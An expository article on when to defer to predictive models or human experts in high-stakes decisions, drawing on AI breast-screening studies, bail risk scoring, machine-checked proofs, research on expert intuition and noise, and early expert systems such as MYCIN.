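# Deferring to Algorithms or to Human Experts in High-Stakes Decisions

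## What it means to defer to a model or an expert

Doctors, judges, lenders and intelligence analysts all base decisions on predictions, and many now work with computer models that make the same predictions, often more accurately. To defer to such a model, or to a human expert, is roughly to go with its answer without working it out oneself. Psychologists, philosophers, statisticians and medical researchers have studied when this is sensible. They all face the question of whether a better record of accuracy is reason enough to let the better predictor decide.

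### A disagreement over a mammogram

In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of at least three radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests. Suppose a radiologist sees nothing in one set of images and marks it as normal. An AI system that has rated the scan as highly suspicious then shows an alert pointing to a small region of one breast. The radiologist looks again and still sees nothing. Suppose also that, over many thousands of scans, the system finds more cancers than radiologists do. Should the radiologist accept the alert?

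Radiologists who use AI to screen for breast cancer have to decide whether to defer to it when it disagrees with them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists reading the scans used an AI system. The system issued an alert 2,233 times after a radiologist had called a scan normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of breast cancer.

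To defer, as the term is used here, is to adopt another's judgement, or let it settle a decision, because of who or what gave it and without checking the reasons oneself. A radiologist defers if she accepts the alert only because the system has a good record, but not if the alert prompts her to look again and she changes her mind after noticing a faint cluster of white specks. A trained model is any procedure fitted to data, from a simple scoring formula to the network behind the alert or a large language model. An override is a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation, as happened with those 1,156 rejected alerts.

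Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes experts from what philosophers call epistemic authorities. Experts meet an absolute standard by knowing more about their field than most people in their community. Epistemic authority is relative to a particular person and kind of question. A source has it if it is so much better placed than that person to answer that its word gives them special reason to believe. A diagnostic model may therefore be an epistemic authority for a radiologist, who is still an expert.

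The definition of deference covers two acts, and a person can easily do one without the other. *Why You Ought to Defer*, by Pearlman and Williams, discusses what members of marginalised groups tell others about their experience, but its distinction also applies here. Epistemic deference is believing something because one trusts the speaker, and actional deference is acting appropriately on what one has heard. The radiologist might come to believe that the system is right and then lose the argument at the conference. Or they might remain privately sure that the breast is healthy and accept the alert anyway, because a needless recall does less harm than a missed tumour. A hospital can order its staff to act on alerts but not to believe them.

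### Checking instead of deferring

Nobody needs to defer when an answer is easy to check. If a model proposes the factors of a large number, anyone can verify them by multiplying, without having to trust the model.

A far larger example came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. No one is going to read the proof's 17 million lines, but they are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains that each Lean proof has to pass a small trusted program called the kernel, and that users then run it through other checkers in the hope that a bug in one will not recur in another. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification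 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it.

Checking the proof did not require anyone to trust Claude, or even to follow the argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports an outside check in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, separately written kernel found no errors. Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true well before they had a full explanation of why. On 22 November, Rubinstein's draft of an account for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

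Even with a machine-checked proof, some deference remains, because somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this version as a well-formed statement, though it will never accept a proof of it. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where specialists had already vetted it. A non-specialist defers to people only about the statement, because Lean checks the proof.

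A radiologist reading a mammogram has no such check. The alert points to a region, so the radiologist can look again, and German radiologists evidently did, since their median reading time was 99 seconds for scans with an alert and 16 seconds for scans that the system had tagged as normal. But the second look comes from the same radiologist who missed the tumour, if there is one. A proper check requires more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, and whether to take that step is the decision in dispute. If the clinic sends the woman home, the only way to check is to wait and see whether a cancer appears.

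### What makes the stakes high

Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, define a high-stakes decision as one that can bring a large financial or emotional loss and is hard to reverse. They also observe that people learn badly from such decisions because feedback is sparse and people see how only some choices turn out. Even the feedback they get can mislead them. In an earthquake simulation the paper describes, some participants spent money on protection that did not work, saw the damage continue and concluded that they had spent too little. Others had protection that worked, saw no damage and concluded that earthquakes were mild.

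Bail hearings have all of these features. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, who faced drug, traffic and gun charges in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018. A judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before trial. Nobody can find out whether he would have appeared in court if released. A judge who releases a defendant learns of the mistake if the defendant disappears or commits a crime, but a judge who detains one never learns whether detention was necessary. In cancer screening, mistakes are harder to detect when the decision is lenient. Further tests show whether a recalled woman has cancer, but a missed cancer may not be found for years. Eisemann and colleagues note this problem in studies that run AI systems on old scans, because if only the AI suspected cancer, no clinic investigated and the woman's true condition is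 uncertain.

When the stakes are of this kind, people also tend to disagree about which mistake is worse. A judge deciding bail has to weigh the defendant's job and liberty against the safety of others, and no amount of court records can settle how much weight each should get.

### Who has the last word

Institutions can divide the work between people and models in four broad ways. The simplest is for people to decide without a model, as in ordinary double reading. The second, more common in the debates about AI, is for a model to advise a human, who sees the output and then decides, as the radiologist with the alert does. The third is for a model to decide subject to appeal. For example, a bank's software refuses a loan, and the refusal stands unless the applicant asks for a member of staff to reconsider it. The fourth is for a model to decide alone, with nobody looking at the individual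 case.

Under the advisory arrangement, the content of the advice matters a good deal. The economist Alex Albright, whose research McKay describes, distinguishes systems that give the human only a prediction from systems that also recommend what to do. This difference had a large effect on Kentucky's judges.

Breast screening has recently moved to full deference to a model for some scans. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reported in September that Vara, the Berlin company behind the system in the German study, had obtained EU clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, had already calculated that if no radiologist had read the 56.7% of all scans that the system tagged as normal, the AI-supported group would still have had a cancer detection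 rate 16.7% above that of the group without AI, with 15% fewer recalls. They did not test this arrangement, and radiologists in their study chose for themselves when to use the system. The calculation does show that one clinic can leave the easy scans to the model and the doubtful ones to people.

### Measuring accuracy

In the radiologist's dilemma, the model was more accurate, but that can mean several things. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on the scans of 115,973 British women and compared its results with those of the first human reader. Follow-up over 39 months showed that 2,001 of the women, or 1.7%, had cancer. The table gives rounded results per 1,000 women and adds an imaginary reader who declares everyone healthy.

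| Per 1,000 women | AI system | First human reader | Clearing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 9.3 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Cancers missed | 7.9 | 9.7 | 17.3 |
| False alarms | 56 | 47 | 0 |
| Healthy women cleared | 927 | 936 | 983 |
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.3% | 98.3% |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the reader gets right. By that measure the human beats the AI system, and labeling every woman healthy beats them both, because about 983 women in every 1,000 are healthy. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on how many healthy women the reader clears. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader clears. Reporting the two separately shows that labeling every woman healthy finds no cancers, and that the AI system finds more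 cancers than the human but raises more false alarms.

The sensitivities look poor because Kelly and colleagues counted as a miss any cancer that came to light during the 39 months, including some that may not have been visible at the start. The system's sensitivity was 91.3% when measured against only the cancers that the screening itself had found. Comparing two published figures therefore requires first knowing what each study counted as the correct answer.

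All of these measures treat the output as a yes or a no. Many models first produce a probability, so it also matters how well they are calibrated, meaning how closely their probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives a set of cases a probability of 70%, about 70% of them turn out to be true. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to rank people who have a condition above people who do not. If a model halved every true probability, it would still rank patients correctly, but too few of them would be sent for treatment. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that researchers report calibration less often than discrimination, and warns that poor calibration leads to systematic overtreatment or undertreatment.

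### From a probability to a decision

Suppose an alert means a 9% chance of cancer, which is about the rate in the German figures (204 cancers from 2,233 alerts, not counting any cancers behind alerts that radiologists rejected). A radiologist who thinks the scan is probably clean would then be right about ten times out of eleven, but recalling the woman may still be the right decision.

To see why, write *p* for the probability of cancer, *F* for the cost of a false alarm and *M* for the cost of a miss, measuring both against the right decision. Recalling the woman has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, since the recall is a mistake only if she is healthy. Clearing her has an average cost of *p* × *M*. Recall is the better choice when the first of these is smaller, which rearranges to

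*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for a recall is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so a 9% chance of cancer justifies one. If a miss is only five times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%, and a 9% chance is too low to justify a recall.

However, the 9% is an average, and the radiologists accepted only some of the alerts. Of those they accepted, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis. If they chose well, the cancer rate among the 1,156 alerts they rejected could be far below the 4.8% threshold, which would take about 55 cancers to reach. So the rule does not show that those overrides were mistakes.

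How much worse a miss is than a false alarm also affects whether to leave the normal scans to the software. In the AI-supported group, conferences reviewed 8,032 scans that the system had tagged as normal. Clinics recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, a rate of about 1%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, those recalls were not worth making. Someone who considers a miss 100 times as bad has a recall threshold of just under 1%, and would want radiologists to keep reading every scan. The British figures also depend on this ratio. A miss has to be about six times as bad as a false alarm before either the AI system or the human reader does better than clearing everyone, and above that ratio the AI system does better than the human.

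Measures of accuracy can't settle how much fright and needless testing among healthy women is worth accepting to catch one more cancer early. That is a value judgement, and patients, doctors and health services can reasonably disagree about it. When a model only makes predictions, whoever reads them still has to make that judgement, whereas someone has already made it for a system that issues recommendations.

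In early 2011, Kentucky used a table of twelve yes-or-no questions to sort defendants into low, moderate and high risk, and judges saw the category. A law that took effect that June recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which judges had been doing in only 32% of such cases just before. Albright compared defendants who scored 13 points, the top of the moderate band, with those who scored 14, the bottom of the high band. After the law took effect, lenient decisions rose by 50% for defendants with 13 points and did not change for those with 14, although the law did not change the risk predictions. Albright's interpretation is that judges could now share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. If so, a judge who followed the recommendation was deferring to the table about the risk and to the legislature about which mistake was worse.

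## How experts judge and when their intuition can be trusted

A radiologist may look twice at a scan that the system has flagged and see nothing suspicious. She may not be able to explain her judgement beyond saying that the breast looks normal. How much that judgement should count depends on how she learned to read scans. Psychologists who study skilled people at work have found some whose snap judgements are remarkably good, but also experienced professionals who are just as confident and predict no better than amateurs.

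### How fire commanders decide

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) found that experienced fire officers rarely followed the usual textbook advice to list the options, score each one on everything that matters and choose the highest total. The researchers interviewed 26 American officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about hard incidents they had handled, and identified 156 moments at which an officer could have done more than one thing. The officers compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of them, and mostly did not feel that they were making decisions at all.

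Klein and his co-authors call what the officers did recognition-primed decision making. It begins with cues, which are pieces of information that a person uses to predict something about a case. At a fire, these include the colour of the smoke, the wind and the age of the building. The commander recognises the cues as typical of a kind of fire he has met many times. This recognition gives him a sense of what is driving the fire, an expectation of what will happen next and a standard response. If there is time, he imagines carrying out that response and gives the order if he foresees no problem. If he does foresee one, he adjusts the plan or imagines the next most typical response. He takes the first option that seems workable, without asking whether it is the best.

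One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was dangling from the supports of a road sign, with two of his crew holding on to her. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens at the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, tried to think of another way to attach it, and then remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. All this took less than a minute. Ladder belts have to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through hers and fell, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope.

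In another incident, an officer led his crew into a house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he was reacting to a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

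Recognition depends on experience with similar situations. At an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week, a fire unlike any the local officers had fought, recognition accounted for only 10 of 22 decisions, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. Klein and colleagues studied how officers decide and did not measure how often they were right. They also relied on the officers' memories, so the interviews are better evidence of how expert intuition works than of how accurate it is.

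### Tacit knowledge

Firefighters on the roof of a burning plastics factory reported that it felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to a beginner, so the commander climbed up to check, decided that this one was spongy, and ordered everybody off. Klein and colleagues remark that nobody can describe what a spongy roof feels like. Firefighters learn it by walking on solid roofs and spongy ones. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, writing in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people have plenty of it. For example, they can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to find the friend.

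Klein later spent several years working out where he disagreed with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist famous for exposing errors of intuition. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopts Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition. A cue brings back something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Chess masters can recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. The paper also describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers who questioned them closely about particular babies found a range of cues, including some missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

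An expert may therefore have good reasons for a judgment without being able to state them. But a person with a groundless hunch cannot give reasons either, and Kahneman and Klein point out that sound and groundless intuitions feel the same to the person who has them.

### Shortcuts that lead to errors

Starting in 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied how people make judgments when they have no relevant skill. They found that people use heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work well enough but go wrong in predictable ways. One is to answer an easier question than the one asked. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at age four. Most people asked to guess her grade average think of one about as impressive as her early reading.

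However, early reading is a weak guide to later grades. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and Julie's reading was two standard deviations above average, in about the top 2%. The best guess for her grades is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average, or roughly the top 27%. Someone who simply matches her grades to her reading would predict grades in the top 2% as well.

Another error is anchoring. If researchers first ask whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people give much higher estimates of the price than if the question had mentioned $30,000. The estimates can differ by as much as $35,000, half the difference between the two figures. The higher figure makes people think of Mercedes and the lower one of Volkswagens. Researchers have also found large anchoring effects in courtrooms and property deals.

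Training does not always help. Tversky and Kahneman's first study asked experienced researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many participants various experiments needed. Their intuitive answers broke rules they certainly knew. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, concludes that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly better than novices' or even chance. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the example of the neonatal nurses. Kahneman and Klein explain that people use a skill if they have it and make these errors when they do not, and someone can write a statistics textbook without being skilled at guessing sample sizes.

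### Why a simple rule can predict better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a higher opinion of heuristics. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed rules that a person with little time and knowledge could use, and tested them on questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The best known rule, "take the best", ranks cues by their validity, meaning how often a cue favours the larger city in pairs where only one city has it. A person comparing two cities starts with the most valid cue, goes down the list until a cue distinguishes them, and chooses the city it favours without considering the remaining cues.

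| Cue | Validity | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-division football team | 90% | No | No |
| Express train station | 80% | Yes | No |
| State capital | 75% | No | Yes |
| University | 70% | No | Yes |

The football cue does not distinguish between the towns, but the train station cue favours A, so the take-the-best rule selects A without using the last two rows. Counting all the cues would favour B by two to one.

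Which answer is better depends on how the cues are related. A validity of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A, while the last two cues give odds of 3 to 1 and 7 to 3 in favour of B. If the cues are independent, the two for B multiply to 7 to 1. Combined with the 4 to 1 for A, this gives a probability of 7/11, or 64%, that B is the larger town. But suppose that governments tend to put universities in state capitals, whatever their size. Once we know that B is a capital, its university gives no further information about its population. The odds become 4 to 3 in favour of A, or 57%, so take the best gives the better answer even though it stops early. Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule works well when it fits the structure of its environment in this way.

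In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulations, take the best was at least as accurate as multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every cue. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, go further and argue that using less information can improve accuracy. To see how, imagine learning a prediction rule from a sample of past cases, then doing it again with a different sample. The predictions will change. Bias is how far their average lies from the truth, and variance is how widely they scatter around that average. Leaving out the part of the outcome that nobody could predict,

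average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a complicated formula has no bias, but its predictions vary from one sample to the next with a standard deviation of 5. Its average squared error is 25. A simple rule that is 3 too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 2, has an error of 9 + 4 = 13, so it predicts more accurately despite its bias. With ten times as much data, both variances fall to about a tenth. The formula's error is then about 2.5 and the simple rule's is about 9.4, so the formula predicts more accurately.

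Take-the-best only requires estimating the order of the cues, while regression requires estimating a weight for each cue that allows for all the others, and a small sample can easily throw those weights off. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, use this to attack the traditional view that heuristics save effort at the expense of accuracy. Their argument does not justify the guess about Julie's grades, which is too high however much data anyone has. Tversky and Kahneman, for their part, called shortcuts "quite useful" in general. The two research programmes are easier to reconcile than their rivalry suggests, but a patient cannot use either to judge whether a particular doctor's hunch is a good one.

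### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust expert intuition, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. The environment must contain valid cues, which are things the expert can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens later. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Cues can be valid even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, good bets often lose, but they make money over time, and players can learn to recognize them.

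An expert's confidence does not show that an intuition can be trusted. Confidence depends largely on how well the information fits together, and flimsy information can fit together very well. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure that he could tell which candidates would make good officers. He still felt sure after figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches that particular patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so infected them himself.

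Anaesthetists meet both conditions for most of their work. When they give a drug, the patient's blood pressure and breathing respond within minutes, and the monitors show whether the dose was right. An anaesthetist's feeling that something is wrong therefore deserves attention, even if they can't explain it. The feeling deserves less attention in a rare emergency they have never seen. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical of professionals.

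Radiologists have good cues, because many tumours leave visible traces, but the feedback they get is patchy. False alarms are discovered much sooner than missed cancers, and the radiologist who read the scan may never hear about a miss. It is therefore easier for radiologists to learn which suspicious shapes are harmless than to learn what they overlook. Practising on old scans with known outcomes could provide some of the missing feedback.

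Parole boards must predict outcomes that are hard to foresee, and they get poor feedback on their decisions. Age and criminal record help predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, but much depends on events after release that nobody can foresee. Like the judges who set bail, board members never learn what a prisoner they kept in prison would have done. If a released prisoner commits another crime, it may happen years later. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance in court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts, with physicians in both groups.

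The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the most thorough test of political forecasters. Starting in the 1980s, he asked 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events. A typical question was whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same, so that the forecasts could be checked against what happened. In results published in 2005, the experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who simply read the newspapers. Experts who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

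Kahneman and Klein infer that long-range political forecasting is impossible because large historical events are too complex. They ask readers to imagine how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The evidence doesn't establish that forecasting is impossible, because Tetlock's experts would also have failed if useful cues existed but feedback came too slowly for anyone to learn them. In either case, years of experience are a poor reason to trust a long-range political forecast.

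### Noise

Experts can also fail by being inconsistent. Kahneman calls this noise, meaning unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case. Two experts may give different answers, or one expert may give different answers on different days.

Kahneman and colleagues had underwriters at an insurance company price the same cases independently to measure how much their judgments varied. The company's executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, which is the gap between quotes of $10,000 and $17,600. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter happened to handle the case.

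Noise adds as much to an expert's average squared error as bias of the same size. A doctor whose estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10 has an average squared error of 100, the same as a doctor who is always exactly 10 too high. Even a single expert's inconsistency reduces accuracy. Kahneman and Klein report that when Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to each of 29 clinicians' own diagnoses, the formula was almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinician it imitated. They attribute this to the formula's consistency.

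Measuring noise does not require knowing the right answer. A parole board cannot find out whether the prisoners it refused would have reoffended, but it can give the same file to several members separately and compare their decisions. Some of the differences may come from members' values rather than their predictions, but the decision still depends partly on which member happens to read the file.

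### How outsiders can choose an expert

Most people who rely on experts know too little about the field to apply Kahneman and Klein's conditions themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and suggests five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that novices would have to be experts to use any of this evidence properly in the disputes where they most need help.

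Novices usually can't assess technical arguments, but Goldman thinks they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Levy objects that a well-prepared industry lobbyist will often do this better than an honest scientist. Goldman admits that a polished performance can mislead. This is probably the weakest of the five sources of evidence he lists for novices.

Agreement is more useful, provided that the experts judge independently. Suppose yes and no are equally likely answers to a question, and an expert who is right 80% of the time says yes. The odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of yes. If a second, equally good expert works independently and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. But if the second expert blindly follows the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many others do the same. Levy points out that good scientists constantly rely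 on one another, and that only someone who knows the field can tell whether they do so too much. A novice may not need to know this, however. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, notes that experts do at least some checking of each other's work, so a large consensus still carries more weight than one opinion.

Goldman sees credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them. Credentials rule out many impostors, but Levy observes that long-running disputes tend to have well-qualified people on both sides. A former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, for instance, supported climate sceptics.

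Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Here, too, each side can accuse the other of bias. Climate sceptics say climate scientists depend on grants, and Levy thinks a novice cannot reliably tell how much that distorts their findings.

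Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. He argues that novices can check some of them because a question that is hard now can become easy later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. A novice who watches someone get many such predictions right has good reason to trust the next one. This is Goldman's answer to the problem, as Worsnip puts it, that people who can tell whether an expert's past claims were true already know enough to manage without the expert.

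Levy accepts this for cases where the result is clear, but says that people seldom keep arguing about such cases. In a lasting dispute, the experts also disagree about what counts as success. Levy concludes that people mostly use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to its graduates, and that someone who trusts the wrong institutions will apply the same criteria and go further wrong.

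Even a visible success may not show that the expert was right. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. The driver can tell that the new pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a patient who stays healthy after a preventive operation can't tell whether the operation was needed.

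## How expertise gets into a model and what is lost

If a trained model is codified expertise, meaning the skill of experts fixed in a form that works without them, then deferring to it is much like deferring to the experts. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that laypeople act reasonably when they rely on specialists whose reasoning they cannot follow, and argues that some AI systems nobody can fully explain may deserve similar treatment. That comparison is more natural if the system got its ability from experts, which depends on how developers built it. They can ask experts for their rules, fit a formula to one expert's decisions, train a network on cases labelled by experts, or train it on actual outcomes.

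### Writing down the rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules. Under one rule, if an organism from a patient's blood is rod-shaped, does not hold the Gram stain, grows without oxygen and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably *Bacteroides*. Each conclusion also needed a certainty rating from 1 to 10, and whoever entered this rule typed 9.

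*Knowledge Engineering* describes how MYCIN was built and calls getting knowledge into such programs a bottleneck. The hardest part was the first, when the expert and the programmer had to agree on the concepts to use in the rules. The programmer was a novice in the field, and the words a specialist uses to explain it to a novice are probably too crude for solving hard cases. The two then worked in a slow loop. The expert proposed a rule, the programmer added it and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken, and the expert tried new cases until the program made a mistake. Some experts struggled to put a number on a rule until they had seen similar rules and could tell whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker, so they may not have had a number in mind until the program required one. MYCIN's builders had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others.

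MYCIN still did well against human experts. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave the same written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, two less senior doctors and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had received, without knowing who had written which or that one prescriber was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists, 62.5% for the best of them and 30% for the student.

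The test had only ten cases, and the raters often disagreed. In one case, four of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did. The other four wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. A low score could therefore reflect disagreement among the raters as much as a bad prescription. The failures were clearer in a case of tuberculous meningitis, where five of the human prescribers, including two of the specialists, gave no effective drug and MYCIN gave one.

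Yu and colleagues suggest that MYCIN did well partly because it was systematic. Once a rare disease was in the rules, the program checked for it every time, whereas a busy doctor may not think of it. The rules also drew on more than any one doctor's skill, because the builders had added findings from published case series and from hundreds of patient records at three hospitals.

Some of the skill was never encoded, however. MYCIN relied on somebody to examine each patient and write the summary. In one case, a purple rash was an important sign of meningococcal meningitis, and MYCIN could use it only because a doctor had noticed and recorded it. Experts also cannot state their tacit knowledge, such as how a spongy roof feels to a firefighter, so it can't become a rule. The expert's sense of where their knowledge runs out is lost too. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe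 that programs of MYCIN's kind often contain no statement of the limits of what they cover. A specialist baffled by a patient's symptoms may realise that nothing fits and call a colleague, whereas a rule applies whenever its conditions hold, unless somebody has written down the exception.

"Codified expertise" fairly describes MYCIN, whose builders wrote its rules by hand rather than training a model on data.

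### Copying an expert's decisions

When experts cannot explain how they decide, researchers can study their decisions instead. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist saw 11 scores from a personality questionnaire for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula, which multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

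Goldberg then compared the psychologists and their formulas with the actual diagnoses. On a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, the typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist each was modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

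A copy can be better than the original because a formula has none of the noise that Kahneman studied in insurance underwriters. Goldberg made this precise with the lens model equation, so called because a judge sees the patient only through the cues, as if through a lens:

*r* = *G* · *Re* · *Rs* + *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

We can fit two linear formulas to the same cues, one that predicts the truth as well as possible and one that predicts what the judge will say.

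- *r* is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- *Re* is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the truth. It measures how predictable the world is from these cues.
- *Rs* is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the judgements. It measures how closely the judge sticks to a linear rule.
- *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
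- *C* is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from their own linear rule in the right direction.

If the second formula replaces the judge, *Rs* becomes 1, because the formula follows its own linear rule perfectly. The second half of the equation is then zero, so the accuracy is *G* · *Re*.

A judge with *G* = 0.9, *Re* = 0.6, *Rs* = 0.75 and *C* = 0.05 has an accuracy of about 0.43, because the first half of the equation gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.405 and the second adds about 0.03. The formula's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If *C* were 0.4, the second half would add 0.21 and the judge's accuracy would be about 0.62, well above the formula's. The two are equally accurate when *C* is about 0.26.

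The formula therefore removes the judge's inconsistency, but it also loses any valid knowledge it didn't capture. That knowledge might be a combination of cues, such as a symptom that matters only alongside another, or something outside the list of cues, such as the patient's tone of voice. Goldberg's psychologists saw only the scores, so their extra knowledge could only have been of combinations. On average they had *G* = 0.68, *Re* = 0.46, *Rs* = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08, so the formula gains about 0.07 by sticking to the linear rule and loses about 0.05 by dropping everything else. The net improvement is small because the loss of real skill is more than half as large as the gain.

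A low *Rs* can mean that a judge is inconsistent, or that the judge consistently applies a rule too complicated for a linear formula to predict their judgments well. To tell which, researchers have to show the judge the same cases twice.

Later studies found that copying real experts helps only a little. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from predicting bankruptcies to forecasting rain. The formulas beat the people they copied in 42 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. Some experts were more accurate than their formulas. For clinicians estimating people's IQ from their responses to inkblots, the difference in correlation was 0.14 to 0.17, which by the lens model equation points to a large *C*.

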